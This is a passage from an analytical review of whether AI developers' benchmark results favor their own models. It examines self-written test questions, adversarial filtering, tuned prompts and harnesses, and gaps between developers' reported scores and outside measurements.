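| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

Figures are in percentage points, rounded after subtraction. Qwen3's questions were hard for all the models, and Qwen3 did slightly better on them than expected given their difficulty. Seven of the eight double differences are within about one percentage point of zero, which chance could produce with a few hundred answers per family. Claude's questions were also harder than average, but that explains only a third of its gap. The rest comes from a single Claude model's answers to 243 questions, so its size is uncertain. The panel averages are also imperfect because they exclude questions that needed a judge and include each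 family's own answers.

*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) went further in separating the questions from the answers. Its 240 questions ask whether a given version of a software package satisfies a rule such as "at least 2.0 but below 3". Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed 60 of the questions, and the remaining 60 came from official software tests. The researchers discarded the models' suggested answers and used two independently written programs to work out the correct ones. They kept only questions on which the programs agreed.

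| Model | Own family's questions | Other two families' questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 74.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 72.2% | +8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4% | 74.7% | +4.7 |
| Claude Opus | 90.0% | 86.9% | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 84.4% | 81.7% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 83.9% | −13.9 |

Only Gemini's difference was statistically significant, and Chen and Liu describe it as the opposite of favoritism. But the whole pattern could arise without any model favoring or handicapping itself, if Gemini wrote harder questions. Gemini would then do worse on its own set, and the Claude and GPT models would appear to do better on theirs because Gemini's questions would lower their average on the other two families' sets. If Gemini's questions were 14 points harder than the other two sets, and those two were equally difficult, the Claude and GPT models would appear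 to gain 7 points on their own questions, compared with the average gain of 5.8 in the table.

Differences in difficulty cancel out when the results for the three families are averaged. The average difference is +7.7 points for GPT, +2.9 for Claude and −13.9 for Gemini, for a mean of −1.1. *SemVerBench* therefore provides no evidence that model families generally gain from writing the questions, and Gemini's low score on its own questions is weak evidence that they can lose.

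The third study, *AutoBaxBuilder* (Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), tested how well models write secure web software. GPT-5 wrote 40 programming tasks, along with tests of whether each program worked and simulated attacks to check its security. GPT-5 and three models from other companies wrote sample programs for checking those tests. The researchers then built 40 more tasks with a separate group of models, led by Gemini 3 Pro. Six models that had worked on neither set served as a control group. Their scores showed how results on one set normally translate into results on the other, which allows for any difference in difficulty.

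Neither group of builders did systematically better on its own tasks than the control group's scores would predict. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on both sets of tasks, with a correlation of 0.93 for working programs and 0.91 for secure ones. But each set had only one main author, so the experiment could miss an advantage that only the main author has. The control group also included older GPT and Gemini models, and if those shared the main authors' advantages, the comparison would hide part of the effect.

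### Why the results differ

The tasks explain part of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues studied translation and chatbot replies, while the three studies that found little advantage used mostly questions with checkable answers. However, *Silencer* found a large advantage in mathematics, where answers are fully checkable. It seems to matter more whether anyone other than the author checks the answer key. The models in *Silencer* wrote their own keys, and another model judged about 12% of those answers wrong. *BenchBench* removed many faulty questions, *SemVerBench* used software to produce its key, and *AutoBaxBuilder* ran its tests on programs from several models.

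This explanation also fits the size of the effects. Without the effect of the answer key, the remaining advantage in *Silencer* is 2 or 3% of the average score in mathematics and less than 1% in language understanding. Most of the double differences in *BenchBench* are about as small.

Sample size explains some of the rest. Each model in *SemVerBench* answered 60 questions from its own family and 120 from the other two. At around 80% accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the study could easily miss a five-point advantage. It found no significant advantage, but there could still be one large enough to change the order of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, whose overall scores were within about two points of each other. *BenchBench* is more precise and makes a general advantage of more than two or three points unlikely, at least for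 questions like these.

Writing the questions, by itself, has the clearest effect in languages that the models write poorly. If a company tests its models in English, on questions whose answers someone else has checked, their advantage should be much smaller than the translation results suggest.

### Keeping only the questions a model failed

Adversarial filtering is an easy way to make a test harder, but it handicaps the model used as the filter. That handicap can be far larger than any advantage from writing the questions.

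Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 36 | 24 |
| A wrong | 24 | 16 |

A's developer keeps only the 40 questions in the bottom row. A gets none of them right, and B gets 24 right, or 60%. The filtered test puts B 60 points ahead even though the two models are equally good.

Real handicaps are smaller for two reasons. First, models share many mistakes. If both models had been wrong on 30 questions instead of 16, B would have solved only 10 of the 40 that A failed and scored 25%. Second, a model may answer the same question differently on another try. Suppose A always gets 40 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 40. It still averages 60%, and on the first try it fails about 40 questions, including about 20 of the even-chance ones. On the filtered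 test, it will get about 10 of those 20 right and score about 25%.

The handicap can also affect the developer's next model if that model makes many of the same mistakes. Adding B to the filter makes the test fair between A and B but puts both at a disadvantage against other models. Only the 16 questions that both failed would remain, and a third model of the same ability, with unrelated mistakes, would still score about 60% on them.

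OpenAI's SimpleQA, a 2024 test of short factual questions, is an early example of a developer selecting questions that its own models got wrong. Most of the questions were included only if GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had given a wrong answer. This filter didn't help GPT-4o, but GPT-4o still answered more questions correctly than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which declined to answer many of them.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert questions, comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, neither of which had a competing chatbot to promote. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that the organizers removed any question that an AI model answered correctly during testing. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which put those three companies at a disadvantage in the early results compared with developers whose models weren't used in the filtering. Those models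 are now long out of date, and any remaining disadvantage depends on how many of their mistakes the current models still make.

Filtering also collects questions with wrong answers in the key, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model gets 90% of the other 980 right. It will fail 98 of those and, if it never matches a wrong key, all 20 of the faulty ones. The filter keeps these 118 questions, so the share with a wrong key rises from 2% to 17%. The rate in Humanity's Last Exam may be similar, at least in physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Such questions penalize models for answering correctly. If a model wrote the key, they would also reward that model, as in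 *Silencer*.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced Google's test of easy questions, which also started from models' failures. The test has 136 groups of four questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each group contains one question that some model had already got wrong and three variations on it. The main score requires a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variations. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the main score.

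*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the exam with 92.4%. A rival's win on Google's own test suggests that the test is fair to rivals, but how strongly depends on which models' failures supplied the original questions. If they were mostly Gemini's, the filter would have put Google at a disadvantage, and the strict scoring would have added to it, since a model that still fails the original question gets no credit for the whole group. Failures from several companies' models would spread the disadvantage more evenly. Kelly and colleagues give two sample questions that models from more than one company failed, which fits the second possibility better, though two questions are too few to settle the matter.

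### When a developer's staff write the questions

None of these experiments tested questions written by a developer's employees. Models gained mainly from unusual wording and mistakes in the answer key, which both come from having the same model write and take the test. An engineer who writes a question and works out the answer independently introduces neither. The engineer's choice of topic may still help the company's model, but these experiments provide little evidence about that because the researchers usually gave all the models the same topics.

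The results apply more directly when employees use the company's model to draft questions or check answers. If the model writes the answer key and nobody catches its mistakes, the advantage that Yuan and colleagues measured should appear in the staff's test too. Asking a model for questions and answers together can also lead it to write questions that it can handle. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, Gemini's average error score when translating its own Bemba passages fell from 8.49 to 2.73 when it had to write a translation along with each passage. The change was small for GPT and Claude.

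Employees may also try out a draft test on their own model and revise the test based on the results. Keeping the questions it failed because they make the test harder, which is called adversarial filtering, lowers the model's score, while looking for faults in those questions and removing some raises it. Suppose models A and B again score 60 out of 100 with unrelated mistakes, and A's developer reviews A's 40 failures and removes 10 questions as ambiguous. If those 10 were no worse than the rest, B would have answered about six of them correctly. A now scores 60 out of 90, or 67%, while B scores 54 out of 90, or 60%, so A leads by seven points only because its developer checked A's failures more carefully than B's.

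## Prompts, harnesses and settings tuned in-house

Two teams can give the same model the same questions, use the same answer key and still get different scores. Each team decides how to word the prompt, what form the answer should take, how many attempts to allow, and what time limit, memory and software the model gets.

### Picking the best prompt

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured how much the wording of instructions affects the scores of embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can search, sort or compare texts. These models take a short instruction along with the text. The researchers used language models to generate about 40 plausible instructions for each of 11 tasks, ran six embedding models with them, and compared the results with the models' published scores on MTEB, a common benchmark.

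Small changes in a prompt's wording could change a model's score a lot. When the task was to spot counterfactual statements in Amazon reviews, a Qwen3 model scored 0.931 with its best instruction, which mentioned counterfactuals, and 0.67 with its worst, which only asked for a classification label. Most differences were much smaller. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be above the median score for plausible prompts.

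A developer can produce this pattern without trying to inflate anything. Suppose its engineers try ten prompts while getting a model to work on a test, and the scores are

66, 68, 68, 69, 70, 70, 71, 72, 72 and 74.

Suppose a developer's engineers try ten prompts on their own model, and the scores average 70, with a best of 74. They naturally keep the best prompt, then run a rival's model once with a standard prompt. If the rival is equally good and would have got the same ten scores from ten prompts, a prompt picked at random gives it 70 on average. The developer's model then leads by an average of four points only because it had more tries, since both models would have scored 74 with ten tries each.

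Even two tries make a difference. One random prompt has an even chance of beating the median, so the best of n prompts beats it with probability

1 − (1/2)ⁿ,

which is 75% for two prompts and 99.9% for ten.

The extra four points could come from a prompt that suits the model or from chance. A prompt that suits the model will also work on new questions, and customers who use it will benefit. If the gain came from chance, the score will fall back toward 70 on the next set of questions.

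Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's results don't show how the developers chose their prompts. A published prompt could also beat the median because the developer trained the model with it. Some published scores were too low. The BGE models used the same instruction, about searching for relevant passages, on every task, even sorting tweets by sentiment, and several of their published scores were near the bottom of the range.

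Rivals' prompts affected a model's rank more than its own prompts did. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave bge-large its best prompts and left the other models with their published ones, its average rank improved only from 4.1 to 3.9. When they gave bge-small its best prompts and all the others their worst, it rose from last place to first. They describe the second result as an upper bound, and a developer is unlikely to choose the worst prompts for its rivals. But a developer that runs every model in its results table does choose the prompts for all of them.

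Prompt wording matters less for current reasoning models on simple tests. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared how popular testing programs set up GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. OpenAI's program gave two Claude models long background instructions and gave older GPT models a single sentence. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and randomness settings on OpenAI's gpt-oss, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, a score in that range has a margin of error of about six points either way, so chance could explain the whole difference.

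### The form of the answer

Practice with a test's format can create a much larger gap. In the study of training on the test task mentioned earlier, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, which had not yet gone through the training that turns a model into an assistant. They described each model's accuracy with the formula

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r.

C is the computing power used to train the model, c is the point where models start to beat guessing, α is how fast they improve after that, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was about 7 points on the MMLU exam questions and 19 points on the GSM8K word problems.

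Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice questions. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests. Models originally trained with more computing power still scored higher, so the practice questions had not made all the models alike. As a check, the researchers gave this extra training only to copies of the older models. The copies gained a lead of about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, which disappeared once all the models had received the same training.

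Another experiment changed only the form of the answer. Testers usually score ARC (science questions) and HellaSwag (common-sense questions) by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant lead under this method, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options, as MMLU does. Leaked questions probably don't explain the difference, because both versions used the same questions.

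The main comparison was between old and new models, but some model families also looked clearly better than others until all the models had equal practice. A developer choosing between two reasonable formats could therefore gain several points by using the one its model has practiced.

### More attempts per question

The best-known dispute over unlike settings dates from December 2023, when Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU and GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. Gemini had written 32 reasoned answers to each question. If enough of them agreed, the majority answer counted, and otherwise a single answer did. The figure for GPT-4 came from OpenAI, which had shown the model five sample questions and taken one answer. Google's technical report also gave both models' scores under both methods:

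| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 90.0% | 86.4% | +3.6 |
| 32 reasoned answers for both | 90.0% | 87.3% | +2.7 |
| Five sample questions and one answer for both | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |

The mismatch that critics focused on added only 0.9 points to Gemini's lead, while the choice of method changed the result by more than five points and decided which model came first. Even with the same settings for both models, a comparison isn't neutral if the developer picks settings that suit its own model.

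Allowing several attempts can also hide a real difference between models. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of tasks on Apple computers, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 73.7% of the tasks on one attempt and GPT-5.4 completed 60.7% in the same harness. When one success in four attempts was enough, Claude scored 85.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 82.8%. A table comparing GPT-5.4's four-attempt score with Claude's one-attempt score would put GPT-5.4 nine points ahead.

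### Time, memory and connections

When an agent writes and runs programs, the server's resource limits can change its score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six levels of computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

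Under the strictest limits, the server stopped a run as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of server errors. Tripling the resources cut this to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, since most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits altogether let the model use methods that need a lot of memory. This cut server errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points.

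Limits can therefore favor one model's way of working. On one statistics task, some models first install many Python packages, which uses up the memory before they have written any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. An engineer who sees the company's own model run out of memory will probably raise the limit, but may not notice that a rival's model needed more time.

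Anthropic tested mainly its own models, so its experiment doesn't show how often such limits change a ranking. The effect was also smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leads below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

The organizers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, and the researcher who wrote Anthropic's study ran the calibration. The organizers now allow eight hours for every task, so the time limit should be less likely to favor any developer. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still sometimes reached its output limit. The organizers say that a setting that allows longer output, which they had not turned on, might have helped.

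The interface used to connect to a model can also affect its score. Many testers use a standard interface that works with models from most companies. Epoch AI reports OpenAI's claim that its own newer interface improves results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer service. Outside testers and rival companies can therefore underrate a model by accident.

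### Noise and unequal elicitation

Some of these problems affect every model, while others help one side. For two models A and B,

observed lead = true lead + (A's gain from tuning − B's gain from tuning) + noise.

Noise can favor either model, and averaging repeated runs reduces it. The average of nine runs has about a third as much noise as a single run. Averaging doesn't remove the advantage from unequal tuning, because model A has the better prompt or harness in every run.

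Faulty tasks can also change scores without favoring anyone. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing the defects raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking (rank correlation 0.958).

An improved harness can favor a developer's model if rival models don't get it too. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed how a harness handled a tight limit on how much text the model could see at once. The new version shortened old tool results and stepped in when the model got stuck. The same model then solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. The changes also helped three other models without further adjustment. If a company used the new version for its own model and the old one for an equally good rival, its model would appear about 17 percentage points better.

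Random variation between runs can also favor a developer's own model if the developer treats that model's results differently. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which ten runs of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. A team that reruns the test only when its own model scores surprisingly low will get too high a score, even if every rerun has a good technical reason.

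### In its own harness, a rival's and a neutral one

Developers may train their models in their own harnesses, as Ronacher suspects of Anthropic. The double difference can measure any advantage this gives:

(A's lead over B in A's harness) − (A's lead over B in B's harness).

A positive result means the models do relatively better in their own developers' harnesses. The calculation needs both models in both harnesses, and few experiments include all four combinations. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan to run a Claude model and a GPT model in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and two neutral harnesses. They have no results yet, and they will measure how often the agents consult a relevant set of instructions, not how well the agents do the tasks.

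*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, none of them Claude models, on 274 office and programming tasks in seven harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI's three models scored an average of 1.9 points lower in Codex than in Claude Code, while the other seven models scored 1.2 points higher in Codex. OpenAI's models therefore had no home advantage, since switching to Codex changed their scores by 3.1 points less than it changed the other models' scores.

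The results were very different on 26 tasks involving images and other material besides text. OpenAI's models scored 5.7 points higher in Codex than in Claude Code, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 18 points higher, but Kimi K3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 scored 22 to 33 points lower. With so few tasks and one run of each, the exact figures are unreliable. But a company that used Codex for every model on these tasks could have made three competitors' models look far worse than they do in Claude Code.

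*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in their own harnesses, in Anthropic's Claude Code and in the neutral OpenCode. Kimi's average score was higher than in Claude Code by 0.055 in its own harness and 0.046 in OpenCode. For GPT-5.5, the differences were only 0.019 and 0.014. Using Claude Code for every model thus put both competitors at a slight disadvantage, but the three models ranked in the same order in all three settings.

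Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in their own harnesses and in four that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes. The averages in this table are calculated from their results:

| Test | Model | Own harness | Average of the four others | Best of the four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 68.9 | 61.9 | 65.4 |
| TUA-Bench | GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
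| ALE-CLI | Claude Opus 5 | 54.3 | 49.5 | 53.1 |
| ALE-CLI | GPT-6 Astra | 56.3 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Claude Opus 5 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 57.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 55.6 | 54.0 | 60.3 |

In five of the six rows, the model scored higher with its own harness than its average across all four harnesses, by about 7 points for Claude and 1 point for GPT. Li and colleagues point out that a model's own harness is often not its best, since one of the others beat it in four of the six rows. But the best of four harnesses is picked because it scored highest, like the best of ten prompts.

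The choice among outside harnesses mattered even more. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude led GPT by 8 points in OpenHands but trailed it by 30 in Pi. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can hang the run, but GPT usually set its own limits. A third-party harness can therefore suit one company's model much better than another's without anyone intending it.

A few experiments do show that models can score much higher in their own developer's setup. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could improve small language models within ten hours. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's harness, Codex, but only 7.7% in OpenCode, barely above the 7.5% that the small models scored with no improvement. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.1% in Google's harness and 14.9% in OpenCode, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Claude Code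 and OpenCode. Claude therefore led GPT by almost 10 points in OpenCode but trailed it by 2.6 when each ran in its own developer's harness. The OpenCode figures come from single runs.

Other tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own harness had mixed results. In *AgencyBench* (2026), the model improved by 20.5% when it used Anthropic's harness instead of the researchers' own, in a sample of ten scenarios. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, from other companies, also improved, by about half as much. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), Opus 4.5 did worse in Anthropic's harness, apparently because it started many parallel helpers and filled its memory with irrelevant text.

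Two studies with tighter controls found little average effect. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested models on 80 private coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. Given the margins of error, a developer's own harness could still give its model an advantage of several points. Compared with the neutral harness, Anthropic's lowered Claude's score by 9 points on repairs to existing software and raised it by 24 points on 19 contest problems, though Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data.

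Liu and Han found that switching harnesses changed the outcome of about 13% of 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, about the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in either of two other harnesses, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the smaller harness effects in other studies, which usually ran each combination once, could therefore be noise, though it is much harder to explain the 30-point gap in Pi that way.

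Together with the *ClawsBench* and *HarnessOpt-Bench* results described earlier, these experiments show that pairing a model with a particular harness can change its score by 10 points or more. They don't support a general rule that models score highest in their own developer's harness. A developer that uses its own harness for every model may be favoring itself a lot, slightly or not at all, and it can't tell which without trying other harnesses.

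### The September 2026 releases

*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the announcements of models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released within about a week in early September 2026. The scores on DeepSWE, a coding test, were 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores do not give a reliable ranking, because they come from separate runs whose settings differed and were only partly disclosed.

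The companies had not run all the models in their tables. Google said that most of its competitors' scores were self-reported and that their DeepSWE scores came from a public leaderboard. Meta mixed its own measurements with leaderboard results and other companies' figures. OpenAI's table repeated several of Anthropic's numbers exactly. Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score if the source is clear and the settings match. But a new model may get a carefully tuned setup at its highest reasoning setting, while its competitors are represented by older results or runs at lower reasoning settings.

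The same model could get very different scores in different announcements. Anthropic and Google listed Claude Opus 5 at 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while Meta listed it at 68.3%. On AutomationBench the two sets of figures were even further apart:

| Source of the scores | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26.9% | 19.6% | 7.3 |
| Meta | 50.3% | 46.7% | 3.6 |

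Claude's lead was 3.7 points larger in Anthropic's table than in Meta's. This is weak evidence of home advantage, because both models scored so much higher in Meta's table that the companies probably used different versions of the test or different scoring rules. A point may therefore not mean the same thing in both tables.

### Should each model be tested at its best?

One defense of tailored settings is that customers use Claude in Claude Code or GPT in Codex, rather than a bare model with a standard prompt, so a shared setup may hide what these products can do. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes this argument against METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The essay says that METR's own harness is almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, and that METR should test models in both kinds of harness.

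METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product seemed to outperform METR's standard harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This weakens the complaint about METR's estimates for those two models, but the general argument still holds, because identical settings can severely impair one model and leave another unaffected if the interface is wrong or there is too little memory.

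Epoch AI says that a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but that finding out what AI can currently do requires testing the leading products. It also warns that customizing the harness for each model risks tuning the harness to the test and makes models hard to compare directly.

Testing every model at its best is fair only if each model gets similar effort, which a developer is badly placed to provide. Its engineers may have spent months working with their own model and a few hours with a competitor's. Quoting the competitor's own published score partly solves this, because the competitor had a strong incentive to tune its model well. But that score may come from a different number of attempts, a larger computing budget or another version of the test, as in the 2023 comparison of Gemini with GPT-4.

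## Developers' reported scores against outside measurements

When a company reports a score on a public test, outsiders can often run the same model on the same questions. Apart from chance, any difference between the two scores comes from how each side set up its run and which run it chose to report. In the broadest comparisons, companies' scores are one to five points higher on average, depending on the tests and how closely the settings match, though a few well-known gaps were much larger.

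### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared companies' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with the results of its own runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight companies.

| Model | Company's figure | Epoch AI's figure | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
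| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that companies had raised their scores by taking the majority answer from many attempts.

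The Mistral row doesn't belong in the comparison because Mistral had not published a GPQA score for this model. Epoch AI instead used another evaluator's result that the company had endorsed. Six of the other seven gaps are positive, and the seven average 1.1 points. If the errors are independent and as large as those in the table, that average has a standard error of 1.0, so it could easily be due to chance.

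But those standard errors are probably too large for this comparison. A model's score can vary because the model answers differently from run to run, or because a different set of 198 questions would have been easier or harder. If a model is unsure of a quarter of the questions and gets each of those right half the time, its score on a single run will typically be off by 1.8 points, and its average over 16 runs by only 0.4. Epoch AI says its samples are large, yet its standard errors stay between 2 and 3.2 points, which suggests that they include variation from the choice of questions. But the company and Epoch AI used the same questions, so an easy set would raise both scores and leave the gap unchanged.

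This makes the test too lenient. Epoch AI would have flagged a company only for a gap of about 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, so all eight companies could have added three points to their true scores without producing a statistically significant result.

The real errors appear to be smaller. Random errors of 2 to 3 points would scatter the seven gaps by about that much, but the gaps' standard deviation is only 1.0. With errors that large, a scatter this small would occur less than 1% of the time. If we estimate the error from the scatter instead, the average gap of 1.1 points has a standard error of 0.4 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.1. So the companies' figures were probably about a point higher than Epoch AI's. Seven models is a small sample for this estimate, and all of them are now old.

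A one-point gap could mean that the companies tuned their setups a little, or that Epoch AI's standard setup produces slightly lower scores for every model. Both are plausible because prompts and settings can affect a score so much. The gap cancels out when a results table uses each company's own figure for its own model, but it matters when a company compares its own figure with an outsider's figure for a rival.

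### Wider comparisons

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so a developer has relatively few settings to choose. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research fellowship program SPAR, covers more kinds of tests. It compared 194 scores reported by developers with outside scores for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

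SPAR's *How We Built This*, the project's account of its methods, suggests a much smaller gap. Its only example is a model called MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. It calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average. The average can't be both 0.2 and 5.0 points, but a typical pair of scores could differ by 0.2 if a minority differed by much more. For example, the average would be 5.0 if three-quarters of the pairs differed by 0.2 points and the rest by about 19. The 5.0 figure is more likely to be the project's actual result, since Donahue (2026), in *About This Project*, also gives it as a key finding.

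If a few very large gaps produce most of the average, they may come from mismatched tests. A language model decided which names referred to the same model and the same benchmark. When settings were undocumented, it also judged whether the two testers had used the same method. The project's audit found 27 problems, including a bias toward the reasoning versions of models. If the developer's score is for a version that reasons at length and the outside score is for one that doesn't, the gap isn't evidence that the developer's testing favored its model. The five points are therefore a poor estimate of how much developers' evaluations favor their own models, but a rough estimate of how much readers should discount a developer's figure when comparing it with a standardized outside one.

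Published scores usually come without the settings used to produce them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported a score. In these cases, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on output length, and developers gave none.

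Most scores also have no second measurement to compare with, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark. Tests of agents were more likely than others to have results only from the developer (15.1% of combinations, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks). Outside checks would be most useful for agents because, as the previous section showed, their scores are especially sensitive to the harness, memory and time limits.

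Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measure. They don't say which organization's score was higher, so this can't show whether developers favor their own models. The count also includes disagreements between two outside testers. The 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and doesn't account for chance, although on a test with 30 questions, two extra correct answers raise a score by 6.7 points. In a broader count from the same study, scores diverged in only 7.2% of the combinations that had more than one reporter.

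*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares two sets of the ability estimates described earlier, one from benchmarks on which leading labs published scores and one from the rest, so it needs no matched pairs. If labs tuned their models for the published benchmarks or reported only flattering results, the first set should be higher. The researchers compared the actual difference with differences from random selections of benchmarks, repeating this 100 times for each of 20 reference benchmarks. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time.

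This is weak evidence against widespread gaming, because a modest effect could easily produce the same p-values. The 20 results also reuse the same data, so they aren't 20 separate tests. The method could also miss a practice that all developers share. If every company tunes its models equally hard for the same popular benchmarks, those benchmarks will just look easier.

### Where rivals' scores come from

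Developers often quote rivals' scores from other sources, as they did in the September 2026 announcements. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, reviewed the technical reports for 40 language models whose weights anyone can download. Twenty-two of the reports took at least some of the rivals' scores from other reports, and only eight reran all the rival models under one setup. Eight included a test by a third party.

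Language models from three companies coded these reports, and no person has checked their work yet, though the two main coders agreed well on these particular items. The sample leaves out GPT, Claude and Gemini, so it doesn't show how often the largest companies rerun tests on rivals' models. Rerunning them isn't always fairer, because the developer then chooses the settings for every model.

Copied scores can be out of date, however. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) examined the launch of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic compared it with OpenAI's March 2023 scores for the original GPT-4, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo. On the MMLU exam questions, Claude scored 86.8% and the original GPT-4 86.4%. GPT-4 Turbo outscored Claude on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both models. Chan didn't consider Anthropic's comparison unreasonable, since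 the company used its rival's published figures and added a footnote about higher ones, and he thought Claude 3 was slightly better overall.

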